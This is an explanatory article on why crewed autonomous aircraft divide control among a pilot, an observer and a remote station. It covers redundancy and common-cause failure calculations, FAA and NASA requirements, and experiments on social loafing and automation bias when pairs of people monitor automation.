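# Why crewed autonomous systems divide control among a pilot, an observer and a remote station

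## What does it mean for a pilot, an observer and a remote station to share control?

Some aircraft and road vehicles fly or drive themselves with people aboard and staff watching from a remote station. In many of these vehicles, designers divide control among a pilot at the controls, an observer, and the remote staff. Each has some power to command or stop the vehicle, so that one failure does not end human control. Versions of this arrangement exist under different names in aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight and automated driving, but no single published standard prescribes the three-way division.

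This example uses an invented small two-seat test aircraft. It resembles real ones such as the X-62A, a US Air Force test jet that AI software has flown with people aboard. Software flies the aircraft from take-off to landing. The pilot is the person aboard who can fly the aircraft directly, whether or not she is doing so. She sits in the front seat, with her hands off the stick for most of the flight. The observer sits behind her and mainly watches. His one control is a switch that disengages the software, leaving the pilot to fly with the stick. The remote station is a distant control position connected to the aircraft by a data link. Its operator cannot move the rudder or the throttle, but she can order the aircraft home, and the software then flies it back and lands it.

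A position's authority is what it is able and permitted to make the machine do, and whether its command prevails in a conflict. When the pilot pulls on the stick and the software disconnects, her command replaces the software's, which is called an override. If she later switches the software back on, control passes back to it. Engineers call any transfer of control between people, positions or automatic systems a handover.

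### Seeing, advising, stopping and steering

"Control" can mean at least four powers: seeing what the machine is doing, advising whoever commands it, stopping it, and steering it. A person who holds one of these powers does not always hold the others. Advice works only if someone else acts on it, so an observer who can only advise the pilot cannot turn the aircraft if the pilot faints.

A stop control is less useful in an aircraft than in a car. A car that has pulled off the road and halted is in a safe state, meaning people can leave it without harm. The test aircraft can reach a safe state early in its take-off run by braking, but a minute after lift-off the nearest one is a completed landing. The observer's switch therefore stops only the software, and it helps only if the pilot is fit to fly.

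Under US rules for experimental uncrewed aircraft, an observer can only watch and advise. Under the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) order *Airworthiness Certification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2017), visual observers watch the aircraft and the airspace around it, help the pilot judge how close other traffic is, and warn the pilot before they lose sight of either. They have no controls and communicate with the pilot only by voice. If the crew lose two-way communication, the FAA requires the pilot to bring the aircraft back promptly and end the flight.

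The observer in the illustrative aircraft has slightly more control, because his switch gives him a control channel. A control channel is a complete path by which a person can affect the machine. It consists of the person, the information that person gets, the controls, the link and the equipment that carries out the command. If any part is missing, the channel doesn't work, so an operator whose screen has frozen has no real control channel, even with a perfect radio link.

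*A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 "Pilot" and "Flightcrew" Requirements* (Cook, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) applies much the same test to the US design rules for small aeroplanes: anyone involved in operating the aircraft, wherever they sit, needs enough information to do their job and enough ability to affect the aircraft. When Cook and colleagues sorted the rules that mention a pilot or flight crew, the largest group, about 40 percent, concerned information going to the crew or commands coming from them.

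The table sets out the positions in the illustrative aircraft. The speeds are rough assumptions for this example.

| Position | What it sees | What it can do | How fast it can act | What would take it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Instruments, the view outside, the feel of the aircraft's motion | Steer, stop the software, advise | Within a second or two if she is following the flight; longer if she is not | Incapacitation |
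| Observer | Much the same, and also the pilot | Stop the software, advise | As fast as the pilot, but somebody must then fly | Inattention |
| Remote station | Position, system data and nearby traffic, all slightly late | Order a return home, advise by radio | Several seconds to send the order, then the whole flight home | Loss of the link |

The pilot and the observer deliberately watch many of the same things. This is human redundancy, in which two or more people make the same check so that one can catch what another misses. The remote operator can see things that neither of them can, such as traffic beyond the horizon, and would not faint if the cockpit air became unbreathable.

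### What the division is for

The design aim is that at least one capable person can still bring the vehicle to safety after any single failure, meaning one fault in equipment or in a person, considered by itself.

Suppose the pilot faints. The observer notices and tells the ground, the remote operator orders the return, and the software lands the aircraft. The observer must not press the switch in the meantime, because that would leave the aircraft to a stick that nobody is holding. Pressing it would be a failure of commission, in which a channel acts when it should not, or acts wrongly. If the observer were instead daydreaming while the software put the aircraft into a dive, that would be a failure of omission, in which a channel does nothing when it should act. The pilot would still have the stick in that case, as she would if the data link failed.

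A software fault is harder to handle because it also disables the remote station, whose order to return reaches the aircraft's controls only through the faulty program. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several channels that the designers had counted as separate. How much an extra channel improves safety depends heavily on how often such failures happen. In the illustrative aircraft, the pilot can still fly, provided that her stick moves the control surfaces by a path the faulty program cannot block. A backup that uses a different design or method from the main system, so that one flaw is unlikely to disable both, is an example of dissimilar redundancy.

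The aim does not cover two independent failures at once. If the pilot is unconscious and the link is dead, nobody can fly the aircraft, and the people aboard depend on whatever the software does by itself. To count as "capable", a pilot must also be more than awake and qualified, and must understand what the software is doing during the seconds when it matters.

Keeping the automation running is a different goal, which engineers usually pursue by other means. For example, they might fit three flight computers, compare their outputs and disconnect any computer whose output differs from the other two. This improves availability, which is a channel's readiness to act when needed, but does less for integrity, which is freedom from wrong actions. If all three computers run the same flawed program, they produce the same wrong command, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The pilot's override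 is meant for this case, when all the computers are working but the aircraft is heading for a hillside.

Conversely, automation can save an aircraft after human control has ended. *Optionally piloted aircraft* (Pearl and Adams, 2026) mentions two types already fitted with systems that land the aircraft if the pilot becomes incapacitated, the Daher TBM 960 and Embraer's Phenom 300EV. Such a landing does not meet the design aim as stated, though, because no capable person is in control during it.

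Safety engineers have a way of putting a price on the person. They grade each possible failure by its consequences and then set a limit on how likely it may be. If the pilot can deal with the failure, it gets a milder grade. Cook and colleagues give the example of a failure that counts as minor because a pilot is there to handle it, with a permitted likelihood of 10⁻³. Without the pilot the same failure could, in the most severe case, count as catastrophic, and the limit drops to 10⁻⁷. The equipment then has to be

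10⁻³ / 10⁻⁷ = 10⁴

or ten thousand times less likely to fail in that way.

These are design targets in a worked example, not measurements of how often pilots rescue aircraft. Several of the contributors work for companies developing uncrewed aircraft, and they use the example to argue that the existing method already compensates for the pilot's absence. But if designers keep the pilot and accept less reliable equipment because she can step in, they also need good grounds for believing that she can.

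### Optionally piloted aircraft

The clearest real examples are optionally piloted aircraft. The FAA defines these as manned aircraft that either the pilot in command aboard or another person elsewhere can fly or control. The pilot in command bears final responsibility for the flight. Pearl and Adams use the term more loosely, for any aircraft that can operate with or without a pilot. Their examples include the K-MAX helicopter, which delivered more than 4.5 million pounds of cargo in Afghanistan between 2011 and 2014 with no one in the cockpit, and a Black Hawk that the US Army and the manufacturer Sikorsky flew with no one aboard in 2022.

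The difference in definition matters here because an empty helicopter has nobody aboard to share control with. In the FAA's optionally piloted configuration, an aircraft always carries its pilot in command, even while someone on the ground is flying it. The FAA gives a separate designation to an aircraft that will also fly empty, and its safety evaluation must cover both configurations.

Centaur, a converted four-seat, twin-engine Diamond DA42, can fly with a crew, without one, or in a hybrid mode. In the hybrid mode, according to Mobility Engineering's *Optionally-Piloted Aircraft (OPA)*, the aircraft is controlled from the ground just as it would be with no one aboard, while a safety pilot on board watches for other aircraft and can take over in an emergency. Changing between the manned and unmanned configurations takes four hours, so the operator must choose between them before the flight.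 The maker, Aurora Flight Sciences, says the hybrid mode simplifies operations in US airspace and shortens the time from development to flight test.

Other operators have divided control by phase of flight. AVweb's *Twin Turboprop Flies By Remote Control* describes a BAE Jetstream 31, a twin-turboprop, that flew 500 miles from England to Scotland under the control of an operator on the ground, while the pilots aboard handled only the take-off and landing. Times Aerospace's *When the pilot is just one option* covers two weeks of test flights over Galicia by the Spanish company Indra, in which a test pilot took off and then handed control to a centre on the ground.

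A more recent case is closer to the illustrative aircraft, because software did the flying. Between July 10 and August 8, 2025, Joby Aviation flew an autonomous Cessna Caravan, a single-engine utility aircraft, in a US military exercise around Hawaii. According to company figures in AIN's *Joby demonstrates autonomous flight defense exercise* (2025), it logged 43.7 hours and 7,342 miles. The ground stations that managed the flights were in several places, mainly on Guam, more than 3,000 miles away. The Caravan could taxi, take off, fly and land by itself and accept a new flight plan in flight, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise*, and every flight carried a safety pilot to monitor the system. About 44 hours of flying can show that the arrangement is workable, but that is far too little to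 reveal a failure that occurs once in many thousands of hours.

The FAA's sample conditions for optionally piloted aircraft give the most authority to the pilot aboard, who must be able to override any remote or automatic system immediately, using normal control forces and without having to overpower a motor. The remote or automatic system must be off below a set height, where a pilot would have little time to recover from a mistake. The operator proposes that height and can ask the FAA to lower it in steps after successful tests, eventually to allow automatic take-off and landing. Only one remote station may operate the aircraft at a time, and that station may not operate a second optionally piloted aircraft. For night flights, the switches that disconnect the remote system must be lit, unless they are on the stick, the throttle or a similar control that the pilot can find by touch.

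The FAA's ten conditions for optionally piloted aircraft cover the pilot, the remote station, the equipment and the circumstances of the flight. None of them requires an observer aboard. The visual observers described earlier are part of the FAA's rules for uncrewed aircraft. The order, which the FAA lists as active, covers only experimental certificates and certain special flight permits, and an airline could not use it to carry paying passengers.

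Industry standards have not filled the gap either. Cook and colleagues consider the technology too new for a "one size fits all" set of requirements, and they leave command authority outside the scope of their paper. A designer who wants a pilot, an observer and a remote station for the same aircraft has to assemble the scheme from separate rules and habits, and decide case by case who may only watch and speak, who may stop the aircraft, and who may steer it.

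## How much does another control channel reduce the risk of losing control?

An extra control channel reduces the risk of losing control only if it still works when the other channels have failed. When channels fail independently, each new one cuts the risk by a large factor. Real channels usually share some equipment, surroundings or training, so a third channel that closely resembles the first two may add very little.

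### The gain from independent channels

Suppose a vehicle is heading for trouble and a person has to step in. Let p be the probability that a particular channel is unavailable at that moment, whether because the person has fainted, the screen has frozen or the link is down. Two channels are independent if the failure of one makes the failure of the other neither more nor less likely. The probability that both are unavailable is then p × p, and for n channels it is

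P(all n unavailable) = pⁿ

With p = 0.01, each channel is unavailable one time in a hundred when someone needs it. Two independent channels are both unavailable one time in 10,000, and three are all unavailable one time in a million. These values are illustrative, and a designer would instead multiply each channel's actual probability.

The formula applies only if each channel could bring the vehicle to safety by itself. In the example two-seat aircraft, the three channels never all meet this condition in the same emergency. Only the remote operator's order helps if the pilot faints, and only the pilot's stick helps if the flight software is faulty. Designers therefore have to count the channels that would work in each kind of emergency.

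### Adding common-cause failures

Control channels may fail together even if each could do the whole job alone. In *The Danger of Common Cause Failure*, O'Connor gives the example of Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, whose three engines all lost their oil and failed because the same mistake had left each without O-ring seals.

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to include common-cause failures in the calculation. It splits a component's failure rate into an independent part and a shared part, with β as the share of failures that come from a common cause. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues use this model in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015).

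The same split works for p. A channel is unavailable with probability (1 − β)p for reasons of its own, and with probability βp because something has disabled every channel at once. All n channels are unavailable if each has its own fault or if a common cause strikes, so

P(all n unavailable) ≈ [(1 − β)p]ⁿ + βp

The result is approximate because it counts twice the rare occasions when both things happen. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, three channels give

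(0.9 × 0.01)³ + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0000007 + 0.001 ≈ 0.001

That is about one in a thousand, a thousand times the risk with three independent channels. With two channels the risk is 0.00108, so the third reduces it by only about 7 percent. The table gives the results for other values of β, again with p = 0.01.

| β | Two channels: losses of control per million emergencies | Three channels: losses per million | Reduction from the third channel |
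|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 198 | 101 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 1,081 | 1,001 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 2,064 | 2,001 | 3% |

Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the term βp, which does not change with the number of channels. In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) argues that this is true of redundant systems in general, and that no amount of redundancy can bring the total risk below the probability of a common-cause failure. Three channels would come within a factor of two of one in a million only if β were about 0.0001, meaning that only one failure in 10,000 had a shared cause.

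The 7 percent figure is pessimistic because in the plain model every common cause disables all the channels, whereas some causes would disable two and spare the third. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) corrects for this by multiplying β by 0.5 when any one of three channels is enough, or by 2 when two of the three must agree. With the 0.5 correction, the three channels in the example fail together about one time in 2,000, so the third channel roughly halves the risk. That failure rate is still about 500 times one in a million.

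Harden (2017), in *How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy*, worked through a similar case for the communication lines between a space vehicle's computer and a remote terminal, using a notional failure rate of one in 1,000 for a single line. Two independent lines would both fail one time in a million, but when Harden accounted for common-cause failures with data from nuclear plants, the figure was one in 14,300. Three lines would all fail one time in 24,300, and eight lines one time in 233,200, which is still more often than two independent lines. Harden used the nuclear data because the aerospace industry had too little of its own.

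### Measured values of β

A β of 0.1 is a reasonable round figure for equipment, since common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, according to Jones. Hauge and colleagues looked for common-cause failures in about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They recommended β values from 11 percent for pressure safety valves to 20 percent for fire dampers, where an industry handbook from 2013 had used 5 to 7 percent. They concluded that earlier reliability calculations may have been too optimistic. Some installations had no common-cause failures in certain groups of equipment, while others had a great many.

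The figures for US nuclear plants are lower. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) estimates that in a pair of similar components, about 2 percent of failure events involve both, down from 4 percent in older data. Each such event counts as two component failures, so the 2 percent figure corresponds to a β of about 4 percent. In a group of three, about 0.5 percent of events involve all three, down from 0.9 percent.

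The number of common-cause events has fallen as well, from an industry-wide average of 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020 (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*). The decline is good for the plants, but it leaves analysts with few recent events for their estimates.

A third similar channel reduces the risk in the plain model by about 19 percent if β is 4 percent, but by about 3 percent if β is 20 percent. However, all these measurements come from equipment such as valves, detectors and pumps, so they can't be used to estimate β for a pilot, an observer and a remote operator, whose failures include inattention and misunderstanding. For a crew, β is therefore useful mainly for testing how much a design depends on the assumption that people and equipment fail independently.

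### What three positions can share unnoticed

The table lists things that the pilot, the observer and the remote station might have in common in the illustrative aircraft, even though they look separate on an organisation chart.

| Shared item | How it could disable several channels | One way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | One electrical fault blanks both cockpit displays and switches off the data link | A separate battery for the link, and a stick that works without electricity |
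| Display | A confusing symbol leads both the pilot and the observer to think the software is off | A plain warning light beside the main display |
| Sensor | A blocked probe gives the same wrong airspeed to both seats and to the ground | A speed estimate from satellite navigation |
| Software | A faulty program steers wrongly and also blocks the order to return | A path from the stick to the control surfaces that bypasses the program |
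| Training | All three people have learned to dismiss the same alarm as a nuisance | Practice with real faults, planned by different instructors |
| Procedure | A checklist omits a step, so nobody confirms who is flying | A separate check by someone using a different list |

Putting an operator at a remote station removes only some of the ways a single fault can affect both her and the pilot. Smoke in the cabin won't reach her. But if both get their airspeed from the same faulty probe on the aircraft, they will believe the same wrong number, and their agreement will make them more confident in it.

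Shared weaknesses are easy to miss partly because they don't always cause failures at the same time. Jones's *Common Cause Failures and Ultra Reliability* distinguishes failures caused by a single external event from those in which two systems fail in the same way for the same reason, possibly at different times. A lightning strike that disabled the displays and the data link together would be hard to overlook. But if the same poor training caused the observer to misread an alarm in March and the remote operator to misread it in June, their managers might record two unrelated mistakes.

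A designer can find some dependencies on a wiring diagram, so a calculation doesn't need β to account for them. In digital control systems at nuclear plants, redundant copies of a program may all fail from the same cause, which is a common-cause failure in the usual sense. A digital fault may also spread to many pieces of equipment that depend on it. Ma and colleagues distinguish between these two kinds of dependency and argue that analysts should model the second explicitly. For a software fault in the illustrative aircraft, a calculation should therefore set the remote station's probability of failure to 1 instead of adding a little to β.

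### Why difference counts for more than number

In the table of β values, two channels with a β of 0.01 fail together in 198 of every million emergencies, compared with 1,001 for three channels with a β of 0.1. The pair fails about one-fifth as often, despite having one channel fewer, because its channels are less likely to fail from a shared cause.

Even an unreliable backup can be valuable if it fails independently of the main channel. Suppose the main channel is unavailable one time in a hundred and an independent backup one time in ten. The probability that both are unavailable is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, about the same as for three similar channels that are each unavailable one time in a hundred. A designer with a limited budget may therefore do better to buy a crude backup of a different kind than another copy of a good system.

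Data on failures in nuclear plants suggest which differences between control channels are most useful. Ma and colleagues sorted the failures by cause and estimated how likely each type was to affect several components together. The estimates were about two to three times the average for environmental causes such as heat, smoke, vibration and debris, 40 to 80 percent above average for errors in design, construction or manufacture, and up to about 25 percent below average for human errors. Putting the channels in different places protects mainly against environmental causes, while using a different method of control protects mainly against design errors, which a copied system would share wherever it was placed.

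Jones recommends separate technologies and manufacturers, shielding between subsystems, and no shared control, power or location. But a different manufacturer doesn't necessarily mean a different design, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes in its guidance for analysts. For example, two companies may have bought the same circuit board.

Spacecraft designers already use backups that work differently from the main system. One example in NASA's software handbook is the Soyuz capsule, which can return on a ballistic path, a steeper descent without the usual steering, if its main attitude control system fails. Another is the pressure suit, which keeps a crew member alive if the cabin loses air. A leak in the cabin wall doesn't puncture the suit, but a second air pump of the same design as the first would be of little use if the wall had a large hole.

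The NASA paper *Common Cause Failure Modes* points out that dissimilar systems can still fail together, which designers do not always consider. Two channels may use different computers, with software written by different teams, and still get their power from the same cable. Such channels need to be physically separate as well as different in design.

### NASA's requirements for crewed deep-space systems

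NASA has a rule about single failures and also warns about depending on redundancy. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024; HEOMD-003, Revision B) sets out the rule. It covers crewed systems for missions beyond low Earth orbit, except the Orion capsule, its rocket and their ground systems, for which NASA has a separate directive.

The system must provide "at least single failure tolerance to catastrophic hazards", meaning that no single failure may lead to a catastrophe. The rule applies to the system as a whole, so the backup for a part need not be another part of the same kind. Engineers must decide from the design and the safety analysis how much redundancy to use and whether it should be similar or dissimilar.

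NASA does not require backups for some parts where they are impractical, such as the main structure and the walls of pressure vessels. For these parts, engineers must follow approved standards and build in safety margins, for example by making a wall stronger than the expected load requires. Other exemptions need the agreement of NASA's technical authorities and the director of the Johnson Space Center.

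Bayt warns that redundancy "does not, by itself, make a system safe". Extra equipment adds complexity and uses mass and power, so raising the level of failure tolerance can make the whole spacecraft less safe. Similar backups may also be useless if unforeseen conditions cause the main system to fail, since the backups will meet the same conditions. Dissimilar backups are very effective against such failures if they are far enough apart. Bayt gives the example of a spacecraft whose backups all get their power through one conduit, where severing the conduit makes all of them fail, however different they are.

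A similar accident happened to a United Airlines DC-10 in 1989. Its tail engine burst, and the debris cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces. A fourth system with lines through the same part of the tail might well have failed too.

Software can cause the same problem without any physical damage. Computers running identical programs can all encounter the same unexpected condition at once, such as a division by zero. The crew may have to restart one or more computers, and at some moments in a flight they don't have enough time to do that. NASA gives engineers three strategies for this case.

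- **System failure tolerance** is the preferred strategy. Something outside the failed software must be able to control the hazard completely. It may be a different program or another part of the spacecraft.
- **Recovery or repair** is suitable when there is enough time to restore the software before a catastrophe. Engineers have to work out how long that is and document the recovery plan.
- **Risk acceptance** is for cases where failure tolerance would be unreasonable, or where part of the flight leaves too little time to respond. The engineers must justify it and explain how they have made the failure less likely.

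The illustrative aircraft could use all three at different times. The pilot's stick provides failure tolerance if it bypasses the faulty program. At high altitude, the crew may also have time to restart the software. A few seconds before an automatic landing, there may be no time to restart it or hand control to the pilot, so the operator would have to accept that risk or forbid automatic landings. The FAA's minimum height for remote or automatic control has a similar effect to such a ban.

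### The objection that redundancy creates danger

Several social scientists have argued that dangerous technologies with redundancy are less safe than calculations like these suggest. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safety devices add parts and connections that can interact in unforeseen ways. One of his cases is the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, where some of the fuel melted in 1966 after a metal plate that the builders had added as a safety feature came loose and blocked the coolant.

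In the worked example with β = 0.1, a second channel prevents about 8,900 losses of control per million emergencies, and a third similar channel prevents about 80 more. If the third channel's switches, wiring and extra messages cause more than 80 new losses, adding it makes the vehicle less safe. The beta-factor formula leaves out these new failures, so a designer has to estimate them separately.

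The political scientist Scott Sagan added two objections about people. Someone who knows that others are also watching may take less care, and researchers have studied this in experiments with pairs of watchers. An organisation may also take greater risks because it trusts its backups to save it. For example, an operator might let the aircraft fly in worse weather because a remote station is standing by. The number of accidents could then rise even if the extra channel worked perfectly.

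Redundancy can also hide faults. If the observer's disconnect switch has a broken wire, the aircraft flies normally and nobody notices until he needs it. Ottermo and colleagues call such a failure "dangerous undetected": it comes to light only in a test or a real emergency. If hidden faults occur at a rate λ and a complete test takes place at intervals of τ, the average probability that the equipment is unavailable is roughly

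p ≈ λτ / 2

The formula divides by two because a fault begins, on average, halfway between tests. Ottermo and colleagues estimate 1.9 such faults per million hours for instruments that measure liquid levels in oil and gas plants. Testing once a year, or every 8,760 hours, gives a p of about 0.008. Testing once a month reduces it to about 0.0007.

John Downer, another sociologist, is more concerned with what engineers claim to know. Nobody could stage enough emergencies to confirm directly that three channels fail together only one time in a million, but a few hundred or a few thousand trials could show that each channel fails one time in a hundred. Engineers can then multiply the results, so they use redundancy to demonstrate reliability as well as to provide it. The multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently, which those trials have not tested. In the worked example,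 a β of 0.1 makes the risk a thousand times higher than the multiplied figure.

In *Factors which Limit the Value of Additional Redundancy*, Anderson, Stott and colleagues examine what happens when designers of crewed rockets add backups to satisfy a rule. They list common-cause failures and increased complexity among the factors to consider. Bayt advises using redundancy judiciously and keeping systems simple, and does not consider a calculated probability enough to show that a spacecraft is safe.

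They reply that these are reasons to choose backups carefully, and that giving them up would usually be worse. Even with β = 0.1, a second channel makes loss of control about nine times less likely. Regular testing can reduce βp, the part of the risk that a third channel barely reduces. If monthly tests replace yearly ones and reveal all the hidden faults, both p and βp fall to a twelfth of their previous values. In the worked example, the risk with three channels would fall from about one in a thousand to one in 12,000.

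The fall in recorded common-cause events at US nuclear plants gives some support to this reply, although counts alone can't show how much of the fall came from better design, maintenance or testing. The record also covers pumps, valves and generators that operators have used for decades. A new flight program has no such record from which to estimate β, so its designers have a stronger reason to give the pilot a way of flying that doesn't depend on that estimate.

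## Does a second person watching catch more failures?

A second person watching an automated system usually catches some failures that the first misses, but the gain is often smaller than it would be if the two worked independently. In several experiments, pairs did no better than people working alone.

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, applies to people the same calculation used for independent control channels, which multiplies their chances of missing a fault. If each person notices 70 percent of faults, two together notice 91 percent and three notice 97.3 percent. But people may work differently when they know they have a backup.

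### Social loafing and automation bias

Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. In early experiments, people pulled less hard on a rope and clapped more quietly when they did it with others. The effect is stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the partner is good at the task, and when both people do the same work. All three conditions could apply to an observer who watches the same instruments as a skilled pilot.

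Having others present can also make people try harder at simple, well-practised tasks. People sometimes work harder to make up for a weak partner too, which psychologists call social compensation.

Automation bias is undue trust in an automatic system. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) describes it as using automation as a substitute for actively looking for information and thinking about it. A person may then miss a problem because the system did not report it (an error of omission) or follow a wrong instruction despite contrary evidence (an error of commission). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Those with only the flight instruments responded far more often than those with the aid.

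Social loafing and automation bias both make the two people's checks less independent. Social loafing means one person relaxes because the other is there, while automation bias may lead both to trust the same faulty system, making it a common cause of their errors.

### Pairs monitoring a simulated chemical plant

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin have tested social loafing in a simulated control room. In 2013, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel had participants monitor an automated process, as one of several jobs, either alone or with a partner. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports that people with a partner checked the automation less and were more likely to miss a failure than people working alone. However, the people working alone had checked nearly as often as the task allowed, which left too little room to see whether a pair's combined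 checks would exceed one person's.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey designed a follow-up to make that comparison. Their 36 participants, all but one of them students, did three jobs at once for about 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals using mental arithmetic, changed coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order, and monitored a system that diagnosed and controlled reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to click on two raw readings, such as temperature and pressure. If they did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared from the screen.

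Some participants did all three jobs alone. Others believed they shared the monitoring with the person at the next workstation, and that only the pair's result would count. There were 144 diagnoses to check.

| Who was checking | Average number of full checks | Share of all diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.3 | 78% |
| Each person with a partner | 84.6 | 59% |
| Both partners combined | 125.0 | 87% |

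If two people had worked independently, each checking as often as the people working alone, they would together have covered about 137 diagnoses. The pairs covered 125, so their gain over one person was about half of what was expected. That gain was not statistically significant, and chance could plausibly explain it, but the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real advantage of this size.

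The researchers wanted people to come to trust the automation, so it never failed during the experiment. The experiment therefore measured how often people checked, not how many failures they caught.

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) filled this gap with two experiments on a similar set of tasks. Some participants worked alone and others had a partner. Of those with a partner, some expected the experimenters to evaluate only the team, and others expected individual feedback at the end. Those who expected only a team result found 25 percent fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the combined performance of a pair was no better than one person's. Those who expected individual feedback performed about as well as people working alone, so their pairs did better than one person.

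### Checks made one after the other

In the experiments above, both people watched at the same time. In other workplaces, one person checks and then another repeats the check. The repeat check is blinded if the second person can't see the first person's findings.

Cymek and Manzey compared the two arrangements in 2022, again with a simulated chemical plant and several jobs at once. When the check was blinded, neither person reduced their effort. When the second person could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner, they checked much less, missed more defects, and did not put the saved effort into their other work. In both arrangements, two people still found more defects than one person alone.

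Cymek repeated the comparison in 2024 with a single task modelled on breast-cancer screening. Participants searched 320 blurred images for a rare letter E hidden among visual noise and decoy Fs, using the mouse to sharpen one small area at a time. Each of the four blocks of images contained nine targets.

The blinded experiment had 60 participants. People working alone found an average of 3.58 targets per block, or 40 percent, while pairs found 6.38, or 71 percent. Two people who each independently found 40 percent would together find about 64 percent, so the pairs did slightly better than expected. Neither partner spent less time searching than people working alone.

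In the other experiment, which had 57 participants, the second person saw scripted marks that supposedly came from a partner. The marks were all correct for three blocks and then stopped in the last one, as if a reliable colleague had become tired. In that block, people working alone found 3.21 of the nine targets, people checking second found 3.05, and pairs found 6.06. The second checkers spent less time on each image than the first checkers, but not significantly less than people working alone. Cymek suggests that having only one job may have made participants less tempted to rely on a partner.

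These results favor paired checking, but the partners were not working together. Their computers were not connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards. Two people in a cockpit talk to each other, may look at the same display, and can convince each other that a wrong reading is right. The experiments show how believing they have a partner affects people's effort, but do not test most of the other ways a crew can fail together.

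Pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.00 over the whole blinded experiment compared with 1.60 for people working alone. A false alarm in screening may lead to another test, but if the observer in the illustrative aircraft wrongly switched off the software, the pilot would have to take over flying without warning.

A partner's quality may explain some of the differences between studies. In a 1997 study by Conte and Jacobs, people who checked documents for errors after a highly reliable checker spent less time and missed more, but those who followed a less reliable checker did not. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) expected social loafing among people who searched simulated ultrasound images of a copper part for cracks and other flaws. She did not find it in those who inspected first, or in those who checked second after hearing that their predecessor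 was very experienced. The predecessor had found only 66 percent of the flaws, so the second checkers could see that their work was needed.

### A robot as the partner

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people also loaf when their partner is a machine. They had 42 students look for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. Some students worked alone, and the others received boards that a robot arm called Panda had apparently inspected and marked. The marks, again scripted, were correct for the first three-quarters of the session and then missed five defects.

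People working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Yet both groups spent the same time searching, uncovered about the same area of each board and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people with the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what it revealed. The study did not measure attention directly.

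The robot and person together still did well. Panda marked 91 of the 96 defects, and people found an average of 3.3 of the five it missed. That makes about 94, or 98 percent, provided that people left the correct marks in place, compared with about 80 percent for people working alone. But the person's job was to catch the robot's misses, and people working with Panda let through 1.7 of those five on average, compared with 0.8 for people working alone. An observer who appears to be watching the screen may therefore be a less useful backup than he seems.

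*Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, by Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, describes "algorithmic loafing", a similar problem in which people follow a machine's recommendations because they are reluctant to analyse them.

### How far the results apply to trained crews

Most of these participants were students or volunteers who were new to the task, and missing something would have harmed no one. A trained pilot has more skill and a strong reason to care, which might make social loafing less likely. But people in a laboratory know that researchers are studying them. According to Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, the Berlin researchers expect a greater loss of motivation in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback, and want to test this with skilled workers.

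The aviation studies found no evidence that a second person reduces automation bias. Skitka and colleagues found that pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation failed to report, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues compared one- and two-person aircrews in 2001 and also found no clear advantage for pairs. Neither study measured how hard each person checked, so social loafing is only a possible explanation. Both people may instead have trusted the automation equally.

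Experienced pilots can also look at a display without noticing the problem it shows. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch cite a 2007 study by Sarter and colleagues in which most pilots looked at the display of the autopilot's current mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for that part of the flight.

McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare and concluded that none had shown that two people detect errors better than one. Two of the studies covered aviation, three chemical manufacturing, and four proofreading and visual search. The review probably includes some of the experiments described here, so it may add little separate evidence. Its conclusion looks too pessimistic for checks made one after the other, since Cymek and Manzey (2022) and Cymek (2024)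 measured gains from them.

Some results from healthcare are more favourable. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* reports that a single check caught 54 percent of wrong-vial errors, while a double check caught all of them. For errors in weight-based doses, the figures were 9 and 33 percent, so two people still missed two-thirds of them. Two independent checkers would catch about 79 percent of the vial errors and 17 percent of the dosing errors on average. The double checks did better than this in both cases, so either chance played a part or the checkers helped each other.

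Some studies found that two radiologists reading the same mammograms detected slightly more cancers than one, some found no difference, and some found that the extra false alarms outweighed the benefit. One comparison found that blinded readings detected marginally more cancers but also produced slightly more false alarms.

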